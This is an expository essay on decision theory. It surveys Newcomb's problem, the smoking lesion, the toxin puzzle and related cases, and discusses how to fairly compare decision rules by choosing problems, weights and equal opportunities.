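In a footnote to *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) considers the rule of taking one box if the million is there and both if it is not, which might seem better. Either forecast about an agent who follows this rule would come true, because filling the box makes her take one and leaving it empty makes her take both. Meacham assumes that the predictor leaves it empty. He excludes agents who take both boxes when they see the million and one when they do not, because no forecast about them could be right. The details of a problem therefore affect which rules a test can include.

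The smoking lesion problem has no predictor. Greene uses a version by Andy Egan, in which Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She believes that smoking and lung cancer go together only because a medical condition, the lesion, tends to cause both. She would enjoy smoking whether or not she had cancer.

Suppose that 200 people in a population of 1,000 have the lesion. Of these, 80 per cent smoke and half get cancer. Of the other 800, 20 per cent smoke and 1 per cent get cancer. About 26 per cent of the 320 smokers then get cancer, compared with about 4 per cent of the non-smokers. But smoking has no effect on anyone's risk, so there would be 108 cases of cancer whether everybody smoked or nobody did.

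Varying Susan's act changes only how much she enjoys herself. The same is true of varying her decision theory, because no theory she could adopt would give her the lesion or remove it. Greene concludes that she should smoke on either test. EDT seems to recommend that she abstain, since smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, though some of its defenders argue that EDT does not recommend this.

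| Problem | Varying acts | Treating acts as evidence | Varying decision theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Transparent boxes | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Take one box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain (disputed) | Smoke |

Both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion involve a strong correlation between an act and an outcome that the act doesn't cause. But the predictor responds to how the agent decides, and the lesion does not. Greene uses the pair to test any theory that claims to be success-first, which should recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion.

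### Three theories designed to do well

Gauthier and McClennen each proposed a theory of this kind, and Meacham later proposed another. Verbeek rejected Gauthier and McClennen's pragmatic foundationalism, and Greene finds a problem in each of the three theories.

Gauthier's "constrained maximizer" carries out an act if it belongs to a plan that would have maximized her expected utility at some earlier time. Greene objects that the theory gives no definite advice unless it specifies that time. On the Thursday before the psychologist makes his prediction, the best plan is to refuse the thousand dollars, but on Saturday, after he has made it, the best plan is to accept.

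Gauthier later narrowed his view, holding that a person should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never made it. Greene thinks this works for assurances but not for threats. A borrower who repays a loan may still be better off than if she had never promised to repay it, because she had the use of the money. But suppose a tenant threatens an expensive lawsuit and the landlord ignores her. Suing would leave her worse off than if she had said nothing, so on Gauthier's later view she shouldn't sue, and a landlord who knows how she decides will ignore the threat.

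McClennen's "resolute chooser" acts on resolutions she has actually made, so there is a definite time at which she commits. If she hears about the psychologist on Thursday, she resolves to refuse the money, and on Monday she does. But in the usual version of the problem, the agent learns about the prediction only when she receives the offer. She has made no resolution, so she accepts, just as a follower of CDT would. Greene objects that any theory that depends on actual commitments will fail agents who have had no warning.

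An agent who follows Meacham's theory does what she would have committed herself to doing if she had had the chance, but she need not have made any commitment. In his main example, which also involves no predictor, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (half the apple, then a quarter, and so on) and offers them to Eve one at a time at ever shorter intervals. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10 units. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any given piece leaves her better off, so standard decision theory recommends taking every piece, and she ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she had taken only the first hundred, she would have had almost the whole apple and stayed in Eden.

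To avoid such results, Meacham evaluates whole strategies. A comprehensive strategy, CS, assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. Its value is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(wᵢ : CS) × u(wᵢ)

Here each wᵢ is a way the world might be, u(wᵢ) is its value to her, and ic(wᵢ : CS) is the probability she would initially have given it, supposing she follows the strategy. "Initially" means before she had any evidence, or close to that. She then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to her present situation. Meacham called this committal decision theory in his 2009 draft and cohesive decision theory in the published version.

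The colon in the formula can stand for either an evidential or a causal connection, and Greene argues that the theory has a problem either way. On the evidential reading, the best strategy includes not smoking, because following it would be evidence of not having the lesion. On the causal reading, the theory correctly recommends smoking, but its verdict on Newcomb's problem becomes unclear. Suppose the prediction was made at noon on 1 July 2017. A one-boxing strategy could have influenced it only if the agent adopted the strategy before then. An agent with no evidence at all doesn't know the date, so she has to assign a probability p to its being earlier than that. If the predictor is nearly perfect, one-boxing is the better strategy only if p × $1,000,000 is greater than $1,000, so p must be greater than 0.001. Greene doubts that p has a definite value. He suggests that functional decision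 theory might avoid the problem, since it considers what follows logically from the output of an agent's decision function instead of what she can still influence.

Meacham admits that his theory has another drawback. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends that she go, even though she believes she won't follow the rest of the strategy. A real person who tried to follow the theory might therefore end up drinking, although someone who followed it perfectly would have a pleasant evening.

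### Changing how a whole population decides

A policy-maker who can influence how people make decisions, for example through schooling, might want to know which decision theory to promote. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, addresses this question by measuring a theory's performance as E(U(d)), the average utility people would have if an outside intervention set everyone's decision theory to d. He complains that philosophers often claim one theory does better than another without saying what "better" means.

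In a preprint, Sjölander also proposes a third theory, "personal decision theory", to compare with CDT and EDT. He defines CDT and EDT using averages for the population an agent belongs to. Under EDT, she chooses the act with the highest average utility among the people who do it. Under CDT, she chooses the act that would produce the highest average utility if everyone did it. Under personal decision theory, she chooses the act that would give her in particular the most utility.

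His main results depend on two assumptions. The first is that people have correct beliefs about whatever their theory requires them to consider. For instance, followers of CDT are right about average effects, and followers of the personal theory are right about the effects on themselves. The second is that a theory affects people's utility only through the acts they choose. This assumption would fail if following CDT made people so introspective that they became unhappy, whatever they decided to do.

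If their beliefs are correct, all followers of EDT act alike, and so do all followers of CDT, because everyone in each group uses the same averages. Under both assumptions, CDT does at least as well as any theory under which everyone acts alike, including EDT. The personal theory does at least as well as any theory.

Suppose smoking would give 60 per cent of people a utility of 1 and the rest 0, while not smoking would give the 60 per cent 0 and the rest 1. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes and the average utility is 0.6. If everyone follows EDT, the average is also 0.6, unless existing smokers do worse than non-smokers because of the lesion, in which case nobody smokes and the average is 0.4. If everyone follows the personal theory, each person does what suits her and the average is 1.

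The personal theory's large advantage, the difference between 0.6 and 1, reflects its followers' better information about themselves more than the value of a different decision theory. They know exactly what each act would do for them, whereas followers of CDT know only what it would do on average. Many philosophers would say that CDT applies to an agent's beliefs about her own situation, and Sjölander himself suspects that some of them already understand it that way. On that reading, a follower of CDT who knew that smoking didn't suit her would abstain too.

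Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption, because the theory a person follows may affect the prediction as well as her act. Sjölander therefore calculates the scores directly. He assumes that the predictor treats two theories alike if they recommend the same choice. CDT and the personal theory both recommend taking both boxes, so they tie. To compare CDT with EDT, let Δ be the amount by which switching everyone from EDT to CDT would raise the probability of a two-box prediction. Followers of CDT gain the $1,000 in the second box and lose Δ of a chance at the million, so their lead is

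$1,000 − Δ × $1,000,000.

CDT does better only if Δ is less than 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.1 percentage points. If Δ is zero, CDT leads by $1,000. In Greene's experiment on theories, the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time and forecasts two-boxing for 95 per cent of CDT agents and 5 per cent of EDT agents. Δ is therefore 90 percentage points, and EDT leads by $899,000 ($950,000 to $51,000).

A predictor's accuracy does not determine Δ. Suppose he bases his forecasts only on people's age, sex and education, and is usually right because these happen to correlate with how people decide. If the policy-maker converted everyone to EDT, the predictor's forecasts would stay the same, and people would each give up $1,000 for nothing. If he instead used eye movements or brain activity, which a person's way of deciding could affect, the conversion would change his forecasts and many more people would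 find the million.

In Greene's idealized case, the predictor remains accurate whichever decision theory the agents use. He excludes cases in which the theory could not have influenced the prediction, such as when the prediction was made before the agent was born. He says a test on such a case would evaluate whatever produced the agent instead of the agent's decision theory. This restriction is reasonable, but it means that a complete description of the problem must include whether the predictor would still be reliable if people changed how they decide.

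Sjölander adds that the best rule may involve chance. Suppose the predictor can tell how likely a person is to take both boxes, and he fills the big box whenever that probability is below one half. Someone who randomly takes both boxes 49 per cent of the time will always find the million and average $1,000,490, compared with $1,000,000 for always taking one box and $1,000 for always taking both. A test that includes only CDT and EDT would leave out this rule.

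### Having a rule and acting on it

In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on what the agent will do, whereas the reward in the toxin puzzle (Kavka 1983, *The Toxin Puzzle*) depends only on what she intends to do. Verbeek used the puzzle to separate accepting a rule from applying it. At midnight, a brain scanner checks whether the agent intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. If she does intend to, a million dollars is in her account by ten in the morning, and she keeps it even if she then changes her mind and doesn't drink.

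Someone who already plans to change her mind does not intend to drink the toxin. Kavka does not let her get around this by hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, or a hitman to kill her if she does not drink it.

Kavka concludes that people cannot form intentions at will, any more than they can believe whatever they like. An intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act. The million-dollar prize gives the agent a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. An experiment on acts would show that drinking only makes people ill for a day. An experiment on the adoption of rules would show that people who always carry out their intentions become rich, but this result is not much use to someone who can't adopt the rule. Kavka mentions that a person who took pride in never breaking a promise to herself could win the money, but most people are not like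 that. A comparison of adopted rules should therefore specify how the agents come to have them and what they must give up to do so.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discusses similar cases involving the self-interest theory, the view that each person's rational aim is for her own life to go as well as possible. He calls a theory indirectly individually self-defeating when a person will do worse at achieving the aims it gives her if she tries to achieve them. He thinks this is probably true of the self-interest theory for most people, during most of their lives.

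In one of his examples, a man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. A stranger drives by, and the man offers a large reward for a lift home, to be paid when they arrive. The man never does anything that he believes will be worse for him, and he cannot lie convincingly. Both can foresee that he will have no reason to pay once he is home, so the stranger drives on.

Suppose the lift is worth $500 to him and the reward is $100. A man with a settled habit of keeping his promises would get home, pay the reward and be $400 better off. An experiment that started at his front door and varied only whether he paid would measure the $100 cost of acting on the habit but not the $500 benefit of having it.

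Some people fail to benefit themselves because they are bad at it. Parfit mentions a man who steals whenever he thinks he can get away with it and often gets caught. The thief would do better if he judged risk better, but better judgment would not help the man in the desert, who makes no mistakes. A low score in a trial might come from the rule itself or from mistakes in following it, so it is worth testing a rule both on people who follow it perfectly and on people who follow it as well as they can.

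Parfit's other main example is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. This desire makes her work rewarding, but it also drives her to work until she collapses from exhaustion and becomes depressed. She would be happier if she worked a little less, but she could do that only if she cared less about her books, and then the work would bore her. So when she overworks, she does what is worse for her because of a desire she is better off having.

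Parfit denies that such cases refute the self-interest theory. The theory gives Kate the aim of having her life go well, not of always acting in her own interest. If she could choose her desires, the theory would imply that she should keep the one she has. It likewise implies that the stranded man should make himself trustworthy if he can. Defenders of act utilitarianism made the same reply to the objection that calculating the consequences of every act would be harmful.

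### Whether a good rule makes its acts rational

Greene's experiment on theories shows that a one-boxing rule is profitable to have. Many defenders of CDT accept this but still deny that taking one box is rational. They argue that a rule can be good to adopt even if it sometimes recommends an irrational act. This argument is one side of the dispute known by the taunt "Why ain'cha rich?". Parfit developed the argument in detail against Gauthier, who held that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that it is in the agent's interests to have.

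Parfit's best-known counterexample in *Reasons and Persons* comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. An armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe, but will probably kill the whole family either way. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber's best option is to flee. Parfit calls this a case of rational irrationality, because taking the drug was rational but what the man does under its influence is, he thinks, obviously irrational.

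Gauthier replied that the crazy acts are rational because they convince the robber. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, changed the example to remove that benefit. Suppose the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them has no good effects, but it results from a disposition it is in his interests to have, so on Gauthier's view it is rational.

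The same article has an example without drugs. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. The first has a bomb and tries to enslave the second with threats. The second protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational for the second to ignore even this threat. He later added the condition that the second must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made his life go better. Parfit then added to the example that the disposition had once saved the second man's life and that a rescue party had just landed on the beach. The revised view still implied that he should let himself be blown up rather than hand over the coconut.

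Gauthier could say instead that the disposition has to be in the agent's interests at the time of acting. That would handle the coconut case, but it would undermine his main aim of showing that it is rational to keep one's promises. Being trustworthy helps a person while she is negotiating an agreement, but once the other side has done its part, she may do better to lose the disposition just long enough to break her promise in secret. The comparison statement should therefore specify how long each rule lasts, because on the island "ignore threats for life" is fatal and "ignore threats until help arrives" is not.

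Gauthier also argued from nuclear deterrence that if it is rational for a country to adopt a policy of retaliating, one cannot consistently call the retaliation irrational, since the policy requires it. David Lewis had accepted that intending to retaliate could be rational but denied that retaliating would be. Parfit supports Lewis by pointing out that the intention is what deters an attacker. In most of the cases he discusses, the later acts are unwelcome side effects of the policy and contribute nothing to its success. Parfit's reply is convincing in the toxin case, where drinking the toxin plays no part in earning the money.

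Believing Gauthier's theory could also be in people's interests, if the belief made them more trustworthy. Parfit answers that a useful belief can still be false. Gauthier had imagined a demon who rewards certain beliefs about rationality, and he agreed that the rewards would not make those beliefs true.

Some of these objections apply less to Greene than to Gauthier, because Greene compares theories that recommend acts, and a drugged man burning his manuscripts is not following any theory. Greene also excludes rewards for holding a particular theory rather than making a particular choice. But the transparent boxes raise a problem for him like that of the man with the coconut. One in twenty followers of the one-box rule will see that the big box is empty. For such a follower, the rule was worth adopting, but following it now costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing. Greene holds that the rational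 act is the one recommended by the theory that does best on average, which implies that she should leave the money. Parfit's argument suggests that she was right to adopt the rule and should now take the $1,000, although someone who could be relied on to take it would not have been following the rule.

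## Choosing the problems and keeping the comparison fair

Both sides agree that in Newcomb's problem, people who take one box end up far richer on average than people who take both. Many defenders of two-boxing say the comparison is unfair, like ranking two card players by their winnings when the dealer always gives one of them the better hand. Anyone who tests a rule therefore has to decide which problems to include, and what must be the same for the followers of each rule when they face those problems.

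### The argument from riches

One-boxers' taunt, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", is short for an argument. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, defend a version about returns that people can know in advance. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out their reasoning in four steps:

1. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box brings more on average than taking both.
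2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. Therefore taking one box foreseeably does better.
4. Therefore CDT commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box because one-boxers foreseeably do better. A two-boxer cannot blame bad luck, because she knew beforehand that she would probably find the big box empty. Someone whose lottery ticket loses, by contrast, can say that the ticket was still a good bet.

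David Lewis, a two-boxer, accepted that he had no such excuse. He replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it was not there when they chose. A one-boxer who finds the million could have had $1,001,000 but took $1,000,000. Lewis said that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, meaning that he hands out the riches before anyone chooses. Greene objects to this description because the predictor rewards a predicted choice of one box, and whether that choice is irrational is the point in dispute.

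Lewis had hoped to show that his reply did not depend on his own view of rationality. If a predictor could put the followers of any theory in the two-boxers' position, one-boxers would have to admit that riches prove nothing. So he imagined a predictor who leaves the million only when he expects the choice that is irrational under EDT. If that choice is taking one box, the million is there for one-boxers and missing for two-boxers, so EDT recommends taking one box after all. If it is taking both, the million goes to two-boxers and EDT recommends taking both. If EDT ranks the choices equally, the predictor never leaves the million, and taking both is better by $1,000. Every case leads to a contradiction, so no such predictor is possible. Lewis concluded, with regret, that the dispute was a standoff, because each side can consistently hold its view about whether the riches prove anything.

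Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, questions the claim that two-boxers had no opportunity to get more. In a Frankfurt case, a man does something of his own accord while somebody else stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Advocates of these cases typically say that he had no opportunity to do anything else. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this description cannot also use the claim about opportunity to defend two-boxers.

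### When two people face the same choice

In the blog post *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz imagines giving a dinner for decision theorists. Guests who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, and guests who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT guests eat better, but nobody would take this as evidence for CDT, because the two groups had different choices.

Both sides agree that a comparison needs people who face the same choice, but they disagree about what makes two choices the same. Schwarz requires everything outside the agent's control to be the same, including the contents of the opaque box. By that standard, two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers. Ahmed requires the agents to have the same information when they choose. By his standard, one-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem, but in the transparent version a person who sees a million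 and a person who sees an empty box face different choices. Functional decision theory (FDT) considers what follows from the output of an agent's decision procedure. Its supporters treat even these two people as facing the same choice, so by their standard one-boxers do better in both versions.

Schwarz admits that he cannot justify his standard without assuming what his opponents deny, and he thinks they have the same problem. A fair comparison should let people differ only in what they choose and in whatever their choice makes a difference to. A follower of CDT will say that a choice makes a difference only to what it causes, so the contents of the box must stay the same, while a follower of EDT will say that the contents may vary, because the choice is evidence about them. Anyone applying the test therefore has to take a side first on the question it was supposed to settle.

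Two-boxers' other main argument has the same weakness. They point out that taking both boxes "dominates" because it brings $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares answer that each theory has its own version of dominance. They think changing the choice while holding the prediction fixed is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, although the sum is still 7336. If the prediction changes along with the output of the agent's procedure, switching from one box to two makes her worse off. They conclude that dominance is not a neutral test and prefer to judge theories by how much utility their followers tend to achieve. But that amount depends on which people and situations are included in the average, so Schwarz's objection applies to their test too.

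The deadlock is less of a problem for a comparison statement than for a claim about rationality. The statement can specify whether the prediction varies with the rule, and both sides can then agree about who gets more money.

### Counting what a choice adds

Some two-boxers want to keep a connection between rationality and riches. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, offers them one in a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe decides that good choosers are people whose choices create wealth, however much they end up with. A man who inherited a fortune may still be a bad investor, and to find out, we have to compare his fortune with what it would have been if he had invested differently.

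With two options, A and B, her measure is

Wealth created by A = average return from A − average return that B would have brought,

where both averages are over the situations that someone who chooses A can expect to face. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes creates $1,000 and taking one box destroys $1,000. A choice is irrational, on this view, if the alternative creates more or destroys less.

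In some games, every choice a player can make destroys wealth. In one, a predictor who is right 80 per cent of the time guesses which of two doors the player will open and puts $100 behind the other. Whichever door she opens, she gets $20 on average, and the other door would have given her $80. Each choice destroys $60, so Chloe allows either.

Another game has two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing if he expected her to take X. He is right 90 per cent of the time.

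| Choice | Average return | What the other envelope would have brought | Wealth created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take X | $10 | $20 | −$10 |
| Take Y | $20 | $90 | −$70 |

Chloe has to take X and ends up with half as much as Erica, who takes Y. Chloe accepts this and says that being rational can make people poor.

Chloe's measure may capture something true about rational choice, but it is a poor test of whether a rule serves its users' goals. The players wanted money, and X earns them less. She also chose the measure only after rejecting three others whose results she disliked, and an advocate who chooses this way can end up with a measure that favors her own rule.

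### Giving both rules the same opportunities

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells keeps money as the measure and looks for a problem that treats EDT and CDT alike. He first describes Bluecomb, a case in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box if the agent has blue eyes. If blue-eyed people happen to take one box and others take both, the blue-eyed people get rich, even though an agent who knows her own eye colour should take both boxes under both theories. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar. If the predictor relies on a brain scan, one-boxers get rich because they have whatever feature the scan detects.

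The comparison with eye colour is weaker if the scan detects how the agent decides, since that would change with her rule. Wells replies that the agent has no control over her circumstances when she chooses, and that we should not praise people for good luck. He accepts success as evidence of rationality only when the agents had an equal opportunity to succeed.

His own problem, the Newcomb Coin Toss, is meant to meet this condition. A fair coin toss determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must accept the box, but she may take it for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying seems absurd, since it doesn't change the contents.

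After the toss, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay and sets a light. If the box contains the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, he turns the light on. If it contains the bill and he expects her to pay, he turns the light off. In the other two cases he tosses a coin to decide. The agent can look at the light at no charge before she chooses, or spend $2,000 to choose without looking.

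For a perfectly reliable predictor, EDT values her options as follows once she has looked:

| | Take the box for free | Pay $3,000 for it |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $2,667 | $3,000 |
| Light off | −$4,000 | −$3,667 |

Suppose the light is on. If she takes the box for free, the predictor expected that, so the light was certain to be on if the box held a cheque and had an even chance of being on if it held a bill. The cheque is therefore twice as likely as the bill, and taking the box is worth 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000, or about $2,667. If she pays, the predictor expected her to pay, so the light can be on only if the box contains the cheque, and she is sure to get $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. Similar reasoning gives the second row, so EDT recommends paying no matter what she sees.

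Before she looks, however, she does not want to pay, because taking the box for free is worth $1,000 on average and paying for it is worth −$2,000. She foresees that she will pay if she looks, so she spends $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free, which leaves her with −$1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free either way and averages $1,000. Wells shows that the two make the same choices if the predictor is right only 99 per cent of the time.

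One objection is that followers of EDT lose only because they cannot commit in advance. If they could, they would look at the light and take the box for free. Wells answers that followers of CDT cannot commit in advance either, so this inability does not explain why followers of EDT do worse.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed denies that Wells has found a case in which EDT does worse. He derives four possible decision problems from Wells's example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well in each. He also offers a case in which followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT but end up poorer. As Weatherson reports the objection, the two agents in Wells's case are in different situations at the first stage, because one expects to use EDT later and the other expects to use CDT. Weatherson replies that the same is true of Newcomb's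 problem, where a one-boxer expects a full box and a two-boxer expects an empty one, so this objection would also rule out the case that one-boxers rely on.

### Why one problem cannot settle it

Frank Arntzenius had already described a bet on which EDT seems to do worse than CDT, and Schwarz gives the details. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90 per cent of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. Whichever she is told, the Red Sox bet has the better payoff, so EDT recommends it, and she loses 70 cents on average. CDT recommends the Yankees, which gains 70 cents on average. Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent and that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of acts.

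Weatherson designed a game to avoid such complaints. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then announces "Up" or "Down". A demon, who has not seen the coin, hears the announcement and guesses how it landed. Before the game, the demon predicted what the agent would announce for each result. The agent receives:

| Coin | Announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
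| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

Any sensible agent announces Up after heads. After tails, a follower of EDT expects 44 if she announces Down, because the demon will have predicted this and will correctly guess tails. She expects an average of only 34 if she announces Up, because the demon will have predicted that too, so he learns nothing about the coin from hearing it and guesses at random. She therefore announces Down. Her announcement then always reveals the coin, so after heads the demon guesses heads and she gets only 40. Overall she averages 42.

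Causal theorists disagree about cases in which the better option depends on the prediction, so CDT does not give a single answer here. Weatherson uses Gallow's theory, under which the agent adds up what each announcement would bring under both predictions. After tails, Up would bring 34 if the demon predicted Up and 40 if he predicted Down, a total of 74, while Down would bring 22 and 44, a total of 66. She announces Up after either result and the demon always guesses at random, so she averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

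Both agents announce Up after heads and differ only after tails, yet the 400 prize that determines who does better is available only after heads. If that prize were below 60, the follower of EDT would do better on average, although neither agent would have reason to choose differently. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT cannot consistently rely on the argument from riches, because it favours them in some problems and their rivals in others. He doesn't conclude that EDT is false or that Gallow's theory is true, since EDT does better than Gallow's theory in Newcomb's problem.

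### Problems that single out a theory

A tester can exclude some problems without favoring any theory. Greene requires that rewards and penalties not depend essentially on which decision theory the agent uses. They may depend on what she chooses, or on what someone predicts she will choose. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, the deaths don't count against CDT, just as poisoning everyone who takes a flu drug wouldn't show that the drug fails. Newcomb's problem meets the condition because the predictor responds to whether it expects the agent to one-box, whatever theory would lead her to do so. Supporters of FDT call problems of this general kind "fair". Schwarz's dinner fails the condition because the menu depends on which theory the guests have endorsed.

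The condition needs careful wording. Suppose Schwarz gave the good menu to guests he predicts would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The menu would then depend on a predicted choice, but the dinner would still favour followers of CDT. Requiring the prediction to be about a choice in the same problem would exclude the dinner, but it would again raise the question of what counts as the same problem, for instance whether someone who sees an empty box faces the same problem as someone who sees a million.

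Like Greene, Yudkowsky and Soares require agents to have correct beliefs about their situation. In *Functional Decision Theory* they remark that making an agent believe she is playing draughts when she is playing chess would reveal little about how well she makes decisions. They argue that the smoking lesion problem breaks this requirement for followers of EDT. If everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The correlation can exist only if other people decide differently from the agent, and she must not know that they do. Greene used this problem as one of his two basic tests. A tester who includes it should say how the rest of the population decides.

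Some fair problems cannot distinguish between decision theories. In Death in Damascus, a man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death will wait in whichever city he predicts the man will choose. If Death is almost never wrong, almost everyone dies, whichever theory they follow. Greene points out that a small change makes the problem informative. If one city is more pleasant, people who follow a theory that recommends going there have a better last day. And if the man can pay $1 to let a coin decide, and Death cannot predict the coin, half of those who pay survive.

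### Giving the problems weights

If one rule does at least as well as another in every problem and better in some, it has the higher score as long as those problems have any weight. Otherwise the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose that rule R earns 10 in common cases and nothing in rare ones, while rule S earns 8 in common cases and 100 in rare ones. If w is the share of rare cases, the scores are

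Score(R) = 10(1 − w)

Score(S) = 8(1 − w) + 100w.

S scores higher when 100w > 2(1 − w), that is, when w is greater than 1/51, or about 2 per cent.

| Share of rare cases | R | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.90 | 8.92 |
| 2% | 9.80 | 9.84 |
| 5% | 9.50 | 12.60 |

A short trial can miss this. If rare cases make up 5 per cent of the total, a random sample of fifty will contain none of them about 8 per cent of the time. R will then win every case in the sample, even though S is a much better rule.

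Weights should normally reflect how often the intended users will meet each problem. The payoffs already include the stakes, so a tester who also gives extra weight to important problems counts their importance twice. Even a rare problem can decide the comparison if its stakes are high enough. In Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 95 per cent of the time, followers of EDT do $899,000 better on average than followers of CDT. If followers of CDT did one dollar better in every other problem, EDT would still have the higher score if more than about one problem in 900,000 were a Newcomb problem. A critic who thinks that nobody will ever meet such a predictor can give the problem no weight, in which case CDT would score higher.

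Giving every possible problem the same weight, to avoid such judgments and stay neutral, can leave all methods with the same average score. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready proved this for search methods, which choose where to look next for high values. Their "no free lunch" theorem assumes that there are finitely many places to look and finitely many possible values, that no method looks in the same place twice, and that a method's score depends only on the values it has found after a given number of looks. Under these assumptions, all search methods have the same average score if every possible arrangement of values has equal weight.

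In a small example, each of three drawers may or may not contain a coin, which makes eight arrangements, and a searcher may open two drawers. One method opens the left drawer and then the middle one. Another opens the left drawer, then the right one if the left had a coin or the middle one if it didn't. Over the eight arrangements, each method finds two coins twice, one coin four times and none twice. The second method uses the result from the first drawer to choose the next, but this doesn't help when all arrangements are equally likely, because the first drawer then contains no information about the others.

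Now suppose that the contents of the left and right drawers always match, so that only four arrangements are possible. The first method still finds one coin on average, but the second finds 1.25. A third method, opening the left drawer twice, never finds more coins than the first and sometimes finds fewer. Its average is therefore lower than the first method's whenever the cases where it finds fewer have any weight. The theorem doesn't cover this third method because it applies only to methods that never open the same drawer twice.

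The theorem shows that equal weights are a substantial assumption. They describe a world without patterns, where experience is useless, and few people choose rules for such a world. The theorem doesn't show that all decision procedures are equally good, because it ignores the time and effort a method takes and assumes that the values stay the same whichever method the searcher uses, which is not true of Newcomb's problem. Greene suspects that no decision theory does best in every appropriate problem, so testers of decision theories need to defend their weights too.

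### Checking a comparison

A reader evaluating a claim that one rule does better than another can first ask who chose the problems. Wells and Weatherson each designed a problem on which EDT would lose. A designed case can refute the claim that a rule never does worse than its rival, but it doesn't show how often the rule does worse. Estimating that requires drawing problems, preferably at random, from the situations users actually face. A library comparing rules for buying books could sample its past purchasing decisions instead of letting each rule's supporters suggest examples.

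It also matters whether the testers set the weights before they saw the scores. If they did not, a reader can work out the weight at which the ranking flips, which was 2 per cent in the example above. If rare cases could plausibly make up anything from 1 to 5 per cent of the total, the results do not yet favour either rule, because that range includes weights on both sides of 2 per cent.

Finally, the testers should check that both rules had the same opportunities. If one buying rule ran only at branches next to schools, the library can swap the rules between branches and repeat the trial. If the problem involves a predictor, equal opportunities may be impossible because they can depend on the rule itself. The testers should then report two results, one with the prediction held fixed and one with the prediction allowed to vary with the rule.

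## What mathematical arguments can establish

Once a tester has settled the goal, the rules and the problems, a proof can sometimes show which rule does better without any trial. Some proofs require only a ranking of outcomes. Others also require probabilities, a long series of choices or a particular way of valuing money. A critic who rejects one of these assumptions can reject the conclusion while accepting every step of the mathematics.

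### Dominance

One option dominates another if it turns out at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Suppose one raffle ticket pays $10 if it rains tomorrow and $5 if it stays dry, and another pays $10 if it rains and $4 if it stays dry. Anyone who wants money should take the first, because it pays at least as much as the second whatever the weather. They don't need to know how likely rain is or how much the extra dollar would matter to them.

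The economist Charles Manski argues that if we judge a decision rule only by the results it actually produces, maximizing expected utility respects dominance but otherwise has no special status. However, dominance alone settles few comparisons. For example, Verbeek's certain dollar and his $100 lottery ticket each do better in some state, so neither dominates the other.

Dominance also requires states that do not depend on the choice. The student who expected more fun from not studying, whether she passed or failed, overlooked this. If studying never causes her to fail, her chances of passing (90 per cent with study and 20 per cent without) correspond to three states that she cannot change:

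| | Would pass either way (20%) | Would pass only by studying (70%) | Would fail either way (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Pass, no fun | Pass, no fun | Fail, no fun |
| Don't study | Pass, fun | Fail, fun | Fail, fun |

Not studying is still better in the first and last columns, but in the middle column she passes the exam only if she studies. If passing matters more to her than fun, neither option dominates, and she has to use the probabilities to choose.

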